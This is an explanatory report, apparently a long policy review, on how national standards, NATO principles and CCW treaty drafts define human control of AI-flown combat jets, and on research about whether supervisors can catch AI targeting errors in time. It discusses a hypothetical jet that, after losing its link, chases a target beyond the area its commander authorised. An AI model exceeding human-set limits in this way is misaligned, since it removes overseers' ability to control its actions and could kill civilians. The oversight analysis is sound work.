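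Turkey has published much less policy. Its diplomats have supported human control of autonomous weapons in general terms, but it does not appear to have published a standard specifying what the Kizilelma's supervisors must do. Internal rules may well require them to approve every shot. The aircraft's successful missile test doesn't show whether such rules exist, because an automatic shot and an approved one would look the same on video.

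### China and Russia

China distinguishes "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones. In a working paper for UN talks in July 2022, it gave the unacceptable kind five characteristics:

1. The weapon is lethal.
2. No human intervenes in or controls it at any point while it carries out its task.
3. Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
4. It kills indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or targets.
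5. It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

The natural reading is that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics, and hardly any weapon that an air force would want has them all. A jet that finds, selects and attacks targets by itself falls outside the definition if someone can recall it or if it attacks only enemy fighters. Weapons that kill indiscriminately are already illegal, so this definition would add little to existing law.

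China says acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must be "always under human control", and people must be able to suspend them at any time. A supervisor would therefore need a working link or some other way to stop the jet, but might not have to approve each attack. The paper leaves a gap between the two categories. If a jet that can discriminate between targets loses its link and keeps fighting, it is hard to call acceptable because nobody can suspend it, but it doesn't meet the five-part definition of unacceptable either.

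China has not published the rules its pilots and operators follow. It showed several uncrewed combat aircraft at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, but observers cannot tell from the designs who may order them to fire.

Russia's definition is narrow in a different way. In its papers for UN talks, Russia has described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a fully autonomous *uncrewed* device, other than a munition, that carries out missions without any involvement by an operator. A fighter with a pilot-observer aboard does not meet this definition, even if its software chooses every target. A drone that destroys itself by hitting its target might not meet it either, if Russia counts such drones as munitions.

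Russia accepts that humans should keep control of autonomous weapons but wants each state to decide how. It has suggested limits on targets, time and area, and says that either an operator or a higher-level control system should be able to change a weapon's mode or deactivate it. The higher-level system might be software, so Russia's proposal might not require that a person watching a jet be able to stop it in flight.

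Russia's practice in combat is even less clear than its policy. The Financial Times reports that Russia is thought to use Lancet drones to strike targets autonomously, though the level of human involvement is uncertain. In July 2026 a Russian drone reportedly killed three Ukrainian civilians with no human involvement, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026). Even if that report is right, the strike doesn't show what Russian rules allow.

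### NATO's principles and the 2023 declaration

In 2021, NATO's defence ministers adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Britain, France, Germany and Turkey were members at the time, and Sweden joined in 2024.

Under the second principle, members should develop and use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and humans must be clearly responsible for it. Under the governability principle, which bears most directly on a flight, people must be able to detect unintended consequences and take steps such as disengaging or deactivating a system that behaves in unintended ways.

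A supervisor would therefore need a way to respond if a jet did something unintended. But the principles do not require anyone to watch continuously, and they let members decide what "appropriate" means and who approves an attack. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that other NATO countries are also debating whether to relax limits on autonomous weapons. They could probably relax national rules a good deal without breaking NATO's principles.

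The 2023 US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy asks for similar things from a wider group of countries. It says personnel should take appropriate care, understand a system's limits and guard against *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. It also says senior officials should oversee weapons and other high-consequence uses. It mentions deactivation only as one example of a safeguard.

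Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and Australia endorsed the declaration, while China and Russia did not. The declaration is not legally binding, and each government decides how to implement it. Australia, for example, lets an Accountable Officer choose the control model, and describes this policy as a way of implementing the declaration.

### Comparing the standards

| Standard | Must a human approve each attack? | Must a human be able to intervene in flight? | Can limits set before take-off suffice? |
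|---|---|---|---|
| UK | No | Not always | Yes |
| France, Germany and Sweden (2022 proposal) | No | Yes, unless technically infeasible | Only if intervention is infeasible |
| Australia | Depends on the control model | Depends on the control model | Not ruled out |
| Turkey | No published rule found | No published rule found | No published rule found |
| China ("acceptable" weapons) | No | Yes | No |
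| Russia | No | Not necessarily; a control system may do it | Left to each state |
| NATO principles | No | Some way to respond to unintended behaviour | Left to members |
| 2023 declaration | No | Suggested as a safeguard | Left to each state |

China's written standard for acceptable weapons is stricter about intervention than Britain's, but that doesn't mean Chinese supervisors have more control in practice. Britain has published rules on training, approval and accountability that outsiders can compare with its conduct. China has published a diplomatic position but no account of how its air force applies it.

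The differences could cause trouble when allies fly together. The Cove, an Australian Army website, counts three policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners. Britain's rules for dependable AI partly address this. If British forces use AI that another country developed, a responsible officer *must* be satisfied that it meets UK policy. When Britain shares its own AI with another country, the officer *should* check, as far as possible, that the partner will use it in line with that policy.

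Such cases may soon become common. In September 2026 Burnham announced an AI and autonomy partnership with the United States, partly to help the two countries' forces work together. A jet designed to wait for approval can fly under any of these standards, though it may react too slowly for some tasks. But a partner that requires a supervisor's approval for each attack would have to insist on a system for requesting it before anyone bought the aircraft, because an order on the day can't add one.

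## What do critics and treaty negotiators mean by meaningful human control?

Campaigners and many governments want a treaty that would hold every air force to one standard, which they usually call *meaningful human control*. This means roughly that people must be involved enough in an attack to understand it, limit it and answer for it. The standard concerns weapons, so it applies to an AI-flown jet only if software helps decide what the jet attacks. None of the main proposals would require a pilot who can take over the flying.

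Some critics think human control is meaningful only if a person judges every attack, while several governments think it is enough for a commander to judge a whole patrol before the jet takes off.

### From a campaign phrase to a negotiating text

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). By 2014 it had become a central theme of UN talks on autonomous weapons. These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers.

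The word "meaningful" rules out token control. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but has no basis for deciding whether to press it. There is still no agreed definition of what would be meaningful. Drawing on earlier reviews, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, list four elements that most definitions share:

- Operators have the training and information to make informed decisions.
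- They have a way to intervene, and enough time to use it.
- Designers have tested the system enough for it to behave predictably and reliably.
- Someone is accountable at every stage, from design to retirement.

Only the second of these clearly requires anything of a supervisor once the jet is in the air, and it is probably the hardest to meet in air combat.

The negotiators have since moved to a more flexible phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which resembles the British standard. They have also weakened what they attach to it. A draft of November 2024 would have prohibited the use of weapons that operate without such judgement and control, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In the next year's draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), judgement and control is only "needed" to ensure that weapons comply with the law, and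 states "should" ensure it. (GGE stands for the group of governmental experts that wrote the drafts, and LAWS for lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, explains that the chair of the group also moved the phrase from the part of the draft on existing law to the part on obligations specific to these weapons. The move matters because if human control were already a legal duty, states would have to respect it whatever happened to the treaty.

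### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to work out what kind of control people need over a machine to be responsible for what it does. They built on a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. As Liu and Xu explain it, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for machines.

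*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons for and against what it does, and to the facts that bear on them. If a commander would call off an attack on learning that the target was an airliner, the system must behave differently when the target is one. The system includes the people and procedures around the software, so a pilot who would notice the airliner and stop the attack can help the system meet this condition.

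*Tracing* means that the system's actions can be traced to at least one designer or user who understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires constant human intervention, and an unsupervised jet could in principle meet both. A jet whose pilot approves every shot could still fail the tracking condition if the pilot must rely on a faulty identification alone.

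Suppose an airliner strays off its route, and an officer on the ground picks it out on radar and sends an AI-flown jet to shoot it down. A pilot-observer aboard the jet can take the controls at any moment, but did not choose the target and sees it only as a symbol on a display.

The pilot's ability to take over makes the jet respond to reasons the pilot can perceive, such as an imminent collision with another aircraft. It makes the jet respond to the fact that the target is an airliner only if the pilot can find this out and taking the controls also prevents the missile launch. A switch like the one in the VENOM F-16s would not necessarily prevent the launch.

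Tracing the attack to a responsible person is difficult here because the pilot and the officer may each understand only part of what happened. The pilot may understand the flying software better than anyone else involved but know little about why the officer, who may know the intelligence well, thought the contact was hostile. The officer may not know how the software behaves as it closes in for a shot. The attack might be traced to a mission commander who understands enough about both the software and the intelligence. The pilot could also become the responsible person if given the evidence about the target, time to examine it and the right to refuse the shot, but being able to fly the aircraft adds little to the pilot's ability to take that responsibility.

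The account's main weakness is that it gives no threshold. Testers could check that a jet breaks off when its target starts transmitting an airliner's identification code, but they couldn't check every reason a decent commander might have for calling off an attack. Liu and Xu consider meaningful human control more a philosophy of control than a specific theory that people can act on. The account is still useful for identifying bad arrangements, including some with a human in the loop.

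### What the law requires of an attacker

The legal argument for human control starts from three duties in the law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law:

- **Distinction:** attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and may aim only at the military ones.
- **Proportionality:** they may not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.
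- **Precautions in attack:** they must do what is feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians, and must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful.

The GGE on LAWS draft affirms that these duties fall on people and states, not machines. Yet Anews explains that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Critics conclude that nobody has judged the particular attack in such cases. A commander may have judged that attacks of a certain kind would be lawful, but whether this one is lawful depends on what is happening when the weapon fires.

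The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a civilian bus that is a military target while it carries soldiers but may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. Proportionality is also a problem, because the same shot at the same aircraft could be lawful over open sea but unlawful over a town where the wreckage would fall. Software might estimate how many people the wreckage would kill, but a sensor can't measure whether that number is *excessive* for the sake of one enemy aircraft.

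The critics' argument seems weaker for air combat than for most other fighting, though. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. It would also ban weapons whose target profile represents a person. An enemy fighter surely belongs with the tanks and warships, which also have crews. These two rules would therefore probably let an uncrewed jet choose on its own which enemy fighter to attack. They would not let it choose an airliner carrying troops, because an airliner is a military target only while someone uses it for military purposes.

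Russia replies that existing law already covers all this. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said that there was no convincing argument for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. The United States has also argued that existing law is enough, according to ThePrint.

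They are right that the law already applies to autonomous weapons. But the governments that accept these duties disagree about what they require of a supervisor. Austria's delegate warned at the same meeting against a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". This disagreement is a better argument for a treaty than the claim that no law applies.

Another reply is that limits set in advance can satisfy the three duties. A commander who orders an artillery barrage judges the barrage as a whole, not each shell. Similarly, a commander could establish that a stretch of sea will contain no civilian aircraft for the next ten minutes, and let a jet attack any fighter it finds there. This reply depends largely on what counts as one attack. A person can judge a whole patrol before takeoff, but if each missile launch is a separate attack, nobody has judged each attack.

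The size of the limits probably matters more than the label. Very little can change over an empty stretch of sea in ten minutes, but during an eight-hour patrol of an area hundreds of miles wide, an airliner could easily stray in. Limits set in advance also do little to fulfil the duty to call off an attack. If the jet can't recognise that something has gone wrong and nobody else is watching, nobody who could act will find out.

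### Who answers for a mistake?

Critics also fear a *responsibility gap*, in which an autonomous weapon kills people unlawfully and nobody can fairly be blamed. In a well-known 2007 version of this argument, the philosopher Robert Sparrow reasoned that the programmers could not foresee what the weapon would do, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, therefore holds in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

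Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of human decisions, and therefore of responsibility, always leads up to the use of a weapon. This is true, but it doesn't fully close the gap. Many people may contribute to a mistake without any of them knowing enough to deserve punishment. A commander who sends out a well-tested jet that then misidentifies an airliner may have committed no crime. The gap isn't unique to AI, since a careful human pilot can also make an honest mistake, but the pilot can at least explain the decision to investigators.

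Adding a human supervisor can make matters worse. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Like the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

A pilot-observer would be an obvious person to blame. Their name would be on the flight record and the takeover switch would have been within reach, so investigators could easily ask why they didn't use it. It would be fairer to ask whether the display gave the pilot good information, whether they had enough time to act, and whether they had the authority to stop the attack. If all three were true, blaming them could be reasonable. Otherwise, the pilot would only appear to fill the responsibility gap.

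Responsibility could instead rest with the commander who decided to use the jet in those conditions, or with the developers and officials who declared it fit for them. Commanders are the more natural choice for a reckless deployment, and developers for a defect they hid or failed to test for. The GGE on LAWS draft requires states to ensure individual accountability through a responsible chain of human command and to have ways to investigate incidents, but it does not divide the blame within that chain.

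### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues think the goal should be *meaningful human command* rather than control. A commander would set a mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and the machine would decide how to carry it out. They model this on mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them choose how. The term "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt, who suggested writing down in advance what a weapon may do, much as patients write down which treatments they would accept.

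Critics of requiring meaningful human control mainly argue that control conflicts with delegation. It seems pointless to build an autonomous system and then make it wait for a person. A supervisor who must always be able to intervene also needs a constant data link, which the enemy can jam, and may slow the system so much that it loses its advantage. Commanders do not control their human subordinates from moment to moment either, yet they remain responsible for them.

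The comparison with subordinates has limits, because a human officer can understand why an order was given, refuse an unlawful one and face a court martial. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a core principle of mission command, does not apply to machines, but they think a commander's confidence in a tested machine can be enough.

The paper's worked example is a fictional uncrewed ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7% detour, and the vehicle's message doesn't reach the commander. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it partway through. The paper presents this as good initiative, which it probably is for an ambulance.

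An armed jet could reason in the same way with much worse results. Suppose a commander tells it to destroy an enemy aircraft but stay inside a certain area. The target leaves the area, the link fails, and the jet follows because its mission was to destroy the target. The commander may have set the boundary to protect an airliner route. Under the GGE on LAWS draft, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, so this jet would not be acceptable.

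Command without any power to intervene would therefore probably not satisfy the critics, at least if the jet may reinterpret its limits. If the jet could never exceed those limits, such command would come much closer to what the Geneva drafts allow. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight with the capacity to intervene. Their definition is stricter than both the drafts and the philosophers' two conditions, so it makes the gap between command and control look wider than it is.

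### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group of governmental experts met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch. The CCW has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. The December 2025 draft included these measures for human judgement and control:

1. Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations.
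2. Limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks it can carry out by itself.
3. Prevent it from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention.
4. Make sure that it can be deactivated in time, or that it can deactivate, neutralise or destroy itself.

The draft still contained much the same measures when the experts met for their last session. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty urged states to keep them. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) reports that two days later Switzerland called a revised version the minimum basis for moving forward, and Brazil said further dilution would be untenable.

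Russia, the United States and others nevertheless insisted on changes that further diluted the text. The experts adopted their report in the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version affirms the need for human control and judgement but omits ethical considerations and any mention of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These omissions matter to supervisors, who can hardly anticipate what an unpredictable jet will do. Stop Killer Robots considers an adequate understanding of a system's effects a key component of meaningful human control.

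Word order may also matter. Docherty had asked states to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". But Turkey's delegate referred to "control and human judgment" on the last day, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, and In den Bosch used similar words the following week. If that is the adopted wording, a government could argue that the judgment must be human but software may exercise control.

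Turkey also put on record its view that the text creates no new legal standards and does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It said a weapon may act autonomously, including to navigate and protect itself, within parameters a human has authorised.

In den Bosch explained in the same session that the text covers weapons that choose targets within a class, but not those that attack a particular group picked by people. The US directive's definition makes the same distinction. But the chair said that coverage under the text depends on what a system can do, whereas under the directive it depends on how the military intends to use it. A jet that could choose its own targets might therefore be covered by the text even if its air force never meant to use that mode.

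### The November conference

In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. According to Anews, the ICRC describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. An instrument need not be binding, so the vote doesn't show that 163 states want binding rules. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding instrument, and in November Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95.

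The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold, who favours a treaty, writes that at about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

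The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). In September, China had said it wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone, and Britain had said it wanted one with broad support. LB.ua reports that Ukraine supported a protocol or was open to one.

The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. It still wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots has similar demands and would ban any weapon that humans cannot meaningfully control.

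Supporters of a treaty could also turn to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. A treaty negotiated there would bind only the states that joined it, and some countries developing uncrewed combat jets would probably stay out.

### Must anyone be involved during the flight?

None of these proposals clearly requires a person to approve each attack while the jet is in the air, and none requires a pilot aboard. The December 2025 draft comes closest to requiring a supervisor in its provision on deactivation, but that provision also accepts a weapon that deactivates itself. A jet that made its weapons safe and flew home when its link failed might well meet it.

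The ICRC goes further, and since 2021 its position has included effective human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation. This would normally mean a person on the loop, who could be on the ground or in another aircraft. Stop Killer Robots' demand for meaningful control might also require such a person in practice, particularly on a long patrol over a busy area, but perhaps not on a short, tightly limited mission.

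The experts' definition could also indirectly encourage human involvement during flight. An air force that wanted to keep its jets outside any future rules could build them to attack only targets, or particular formations, that a person has picked. In a fast-moving air battle, the person would often have to do so during the flight.

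## Can a human supervisor notice a mistake and correct it in time?

Liu and Xu describe human oversight as the ability to make informed choices in adequate time. In air combat these two requirements conflict, because a supervisor needs time to become informed. A supervisor with a minute and a second source of evidence can probably stop a bad attack, but one with ten seconds can probably catch only mistakes that are obvious at a glance.

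No published study appears to have measured how quickly people stop an AI-flown jet from attacking the wrong aircraft. The evidence comes instead from driving simulators, identification tests, experiments on pilots' trust, and accidents with older automated weapons.

### From noticing to a response

Suppose a CCA mistakes an airliner for a bomber and is about to attack it. Stopping the attack takes five steps, the last of which depends on the jet:

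1. Notice: see that something about the target looks wrong, such as its steady course along an air route.
2. Understand: find out what the target is, perhaps by checking its transponder signal or asking the crew of a command aircraft.
3. Decide: weigh the risk of killing passengers against the risk of letting a bomber through.
4. Act: send the veto.
5. Response: the jet receives the veto and breaks off.

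Most takeover experiments don't measure how long people take to notice a problem themselves, because a signal tells them when to act. A supervisor may get no such signal when the AI selects the wrong target, since software that could detect the error would probably not have made it.

Many of the measured takeover times come from cars. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 miles an hour. When prompted to take over in non-urgent situations, the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The median was about 4.5 seconds for drivers who had only been monitoring the car and 6 seconds for those who had also been reading. A safety rule has to work for slow drivers too, so the spread matters more than the median. The task was also fairly easy, since the drivers could see the road and already knew what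 they had to do.

Pilots also need longer to work out a problem themselves than to obey an alert. The collision-avoidance system on airliners allows them about five seconds to start following an order to climb or descend. By then, the system has already detected the threat and selected the response. In simulator tests after an airliner ditched in the Hudson River in 2009, US investigators added a 35-second delay to allow for the time the crew needed to recognise the bird strike and decide where to go. That crew was highly experienced, and a loss of thrust in both engines is hard to miss.

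### A hundred seconds or ten

Two jets flying towards each other at a combined 600 metres per second close a 60 km gap in 100 seconds and a 6 km gap in 10. The times in this table are illustrative, not measured, but they add up to about the delay that the Hudson investigators used.

| Step | Illustrative time | Total elapsed | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 5 s | 5 s | 3 km |
| Understand | 15 s | 20 s | 12 km |
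| Decide | 10 s | 30 s | 18 km |
| Act | 3 s | 33 s | 19.8 km |
| Jet responds | 2 s | 35 s | 21 km |

If the mistake becomes visible at 60 km, there is time for all five steps, with 65 seconds left before the jets meet. If it becomes visible at 6 km, the supervisor has noticed the problem and is a third of the way to understanding it when the jets meet.

However, the supervisor has to stop the missile launch, which may come long before the jets meet. If the CCA is set to fire at 40 km, a supervisor who could first spot the mistake at 60 km has only 33 seconds to stop it. On the table's numbers, the veto goes out just as the jet is firing, and the supervisor can't count on calling the missile back.

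A pilot-observer has less time in a dogfight, but the job is simpler. The typical mistake is a dangerous manoeuvre, which the pilot can see and feel, and can correct by taking the controls. Noticing, understanding and deciding might take a second each, so the whole sequence could fit into ten seconds. Sometimes even that is too slow. In the X-62A's dogfights, the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, which put them little more than a second apart. If the agent had turned the wrong way then, the safety pilot could have done little to correct it.

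Beyond visual range, the supervisor has more time but often only the same sensor data as the software. The supervisor may then be unable to tell an attack on an airliner from an attack on a bomber without information the software lacked or misread.

### Watching a system that is nearly always right

People are also poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals. He asked people to watch a pointer for two hours as it moved in small, regular jumps, and to report the occasional double jump. They missed noticeably more double jumps after the first half hour.

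A CCA patrol could last for hours with nothing for its supervisor to correct. The published tests of AI-flown fighters provide little evidence about whether a supervisor would stay attentive for that long. In Have Remy, for example, crews watched one short manoeuvre at a time, so they had little time to get bored and knew when to pay attention.

More accurate software can make human supervision worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made more automation bias errors with consistently very accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An air force therefore can't assume that its supervisors will catch the same share of mistakes as its software improves. This isn't a reason to prefer less accurate software, since better software makes fewer mistakes in the first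 place.

### Who follows bad advice?

Automation bias can lead people to fail to act because the system gave no warning, or to follow a wrong recommendation. Experiments on identifying aircraft have mostly tested the second error.

The largest study, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person saw ten pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each one as friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave advice that was randomly right or wrong, and the person could change their answer.

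The estimated probability that people changed their answers after advice from the AI was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. People also deferred more when the task was harder. Those who had identified every aircraft correctly during practice deferred to the AI 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had got them all wrong.

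Changing an answer was sometimes right, so these figures measure reliance on the software rather than error. They still suggest that a supervisor who is good at identifying aircraft without help will be more willing to disagree with the software. An air force that leaves identification to software may therefore need to keep training its supervisors to identify aircraft themselves.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Across all trials with AI advice on the easier pictures, whether the AI was right or wrong, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the public in 9%. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and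 skill at the task.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Judging by the trial counts, this figure seems to include trials in which participants had already answered correctly and had no reason to change their answer, so it probably overstates their distrust of the AI.

The cadets' results are encouraging evidence that military supervisors need not be unusually gullible. But the cadets were not pilots, were not under fire, and had committed to an answer before they saw the advice. Someone supervising a CCA would often see the software's label first, which could make it harder to form an independent view.

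*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) came closer to real CCA supervision. It tested 14 military pilots, who averaged about 1,600 flight hours, and 14 people with almost no flying experience. Each sat in an F-16 simulator and used a tablet to direct four simulated CCAs against enemy air defences. The tablet showed a confidence score for each of five possible targets, some of which were decoys. Participants were told to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack, but they could check the readings from individual drones.

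When the scores were wrong throughout a mission or only at the start, participants identified fewer targets correctly. They also followed fewer recommendations, so they noticed a problem. But their trust depended heavily on how a mission began. When the first three scores were right and the last two wrong, they reported about as much trust as when all five were right.

This could be dangerous in war, because an enemy might leave the software alone at first and deceive it later. The simulator was also easier than combat in one way, since participants learned after each decision whether they had been right. The accuracy results combine pilots and novices, so they don't show how well the pilots did alone. Scielzo and Lin work for CAE, a company that sells military training.

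### What Air Combat Evolution measured

DARPA's ACE programme, which ran the X-62A dogfights, also studied whether pilots could leave the dogfighting to an AI agent while they managed a larger battle. The pilots would need to check the agent often enough to catch its mistakes, but not so often that they had no attention left for the battle.

Researchers at the University of Iowa tested this in two-seat L-29 jet trainers. A safety pilot in the front seat followed an AI's control inputs, so that the aircraft seemed to the pilot in the back to be flying itself, according to Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations*. The pilot in the back worked on a battle management task. In one experiment, nine pilots flew nine combat scenarios this way.

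Besides considering what pilots said about their trust, the researchers tracked where the pilots' heads and eyes were pointing to compare how long they spent checking on the autonomy with how long they spent on the battle task. Cockpit sensors also recorded physiological responses. *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022) describes the method as dividing the pilot's attention and measuring how the workload is distributed.

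The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL) tested 17 active-duty military aviators on a simulated multitasking job and found that their stated trust was not enough to predict how they used the automation. This is a good reason to measure behaviour. Eye tracking is one way to do so, but a pilot who looks away may trust the agent or may just be busy.

ACE's other main measure was time per disengagement, or how long the AI flew before the pilot took over. Developers of self-driving cars use a similar measure, miles per disengagement. A long interval can mean that the AI flew well or that the pilot missed its mistakes. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to introduce known errors and count how many the pilots caught.

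The measure also requires many flights. Javorsek, an Air Force colonel who had managed ACE, contrasted the hundreds of self-driving cars on Californian roads with the one or two aircraft available for testing air combat autonomy. A short run of flights without a takeover proves little, because agents that needed correcting on one flight in ten would still have about an 11% chance of completing 21 flights in a row without needing correction.

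The company SoarTech led the first phase of the work on measuring trust, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human – AI Trust*. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, SoarTech's slides on dogfighting autonomy, borrows a definition of misplaced trust that compares three probabilities:

- P(auto): the chance that the agent succeeds at the task
- P(man): the chance that the pilot would succeed at it by hand
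- P(trust): the pilot's estimate of P(auto).

A pilot trusts the agent too much if P(trust) > P(man) > P(auto), and too little if P(trust) < P(man) < P(auto). Suppose that from a certain position the agent would win 60% of fights (P(auto)), the pilot would win 70% (P(man)), and the pilot thinks the agent would win 80% (P(trust)). The pilot would then leave the agent in control even though taking over would be better. Applying this definition requires good estimates of P(auto) and P(man) in the given situation. Such estimates may not exist for identifying targets when an enemy is using new decoys.

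SoarTech built a virtual-reality cockpit display to correct misplaced trust in the AI agent. It showed whether the agent was on the offensive or the defensive, estimated its chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and was meant to warn of hard manoeuvres. Pilots found the offensive/defensive indicator useful, though some wanted to see it only when the agent was on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to compute reliably. The agents also reassessed the fight several times a second, so designers had to slow the display to a speed people could follow. A supervisor therefore sees a delayed and simplified version of what the software is doing.

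The clearest published result from this line of work comes from *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), which ACE partly funded. Pilots did combat-related tasks during live aerial manoeuvres while an AI agent appeared to control the aircraft. When the researchers added a system that helped pilots divide their attention, the pilots performed their tasks better, trusted the agent more and had a lower mental workload. Such a system could help a busy pilot-observer, but these results don't show that it helps pilots catch more of the agent's mistakes.

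DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports another simulator event, held in January 2023, and plans for trust experiments in the X-62A later that year, but gives no results from either. DARPA does not appear to have published how long each disengagement took or what share of the deliberate errors pilots caught, if it measured the latter.

### How many aircraft can one person manage?

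Each additional jet competes for the same supervisor's attention. In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed a simple estimate of *fan-out*, the number of robots one person can manage:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a supervisor can safely leave a vehicle alone, and interaction time is how long each round of attention takes. Suppose a jet can be left alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. In those 60 seconds the supervisor can attend to three other jets, so the fan-out, or the number of jets one person can supervise, is 60 ÷ 20 + 1 = 4. The supervisor is busy all the time, because four turns of 20 seconds fill the 80-second cycle.

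The estimate works best when the vehicles need attention at different times. In combat they are likely to need it at the same time, since one group of enemy fighters can threaten them all. If four jets each propose a target at once, the supervisor reaches the last proposal after 60 seconds. If that jet and its target are closing at 600 metres per second, they will be 36 km nearer each other by then.

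Combat would also change the two times in the formula. If a nearby threat cut the neglect time to 10 seconds and a proper check of a target took 40, the fan-out would be 1.25, so in practice a supervisor could manage only one jet. To keep managing four, the supervisor would have to glance at each target instead of checking it properly.

In 2008, Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell tried to correct for some of this by including the time that drones spend waiting while their operator is busy, is switching between them or has failed to notice that one needs help. The predicted number of drones per operator fell by up to 67%, mostly because of delays in noticing that a drone needed help. A cut of that size would reduce four jets to little more than one. The two CCAs per fighter in the US Air Force's purchasing plans may be manageable on a quiet patrol but could be too many in a fight, especially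 for a pilot who is also flying.

### The Patriot shootdowns

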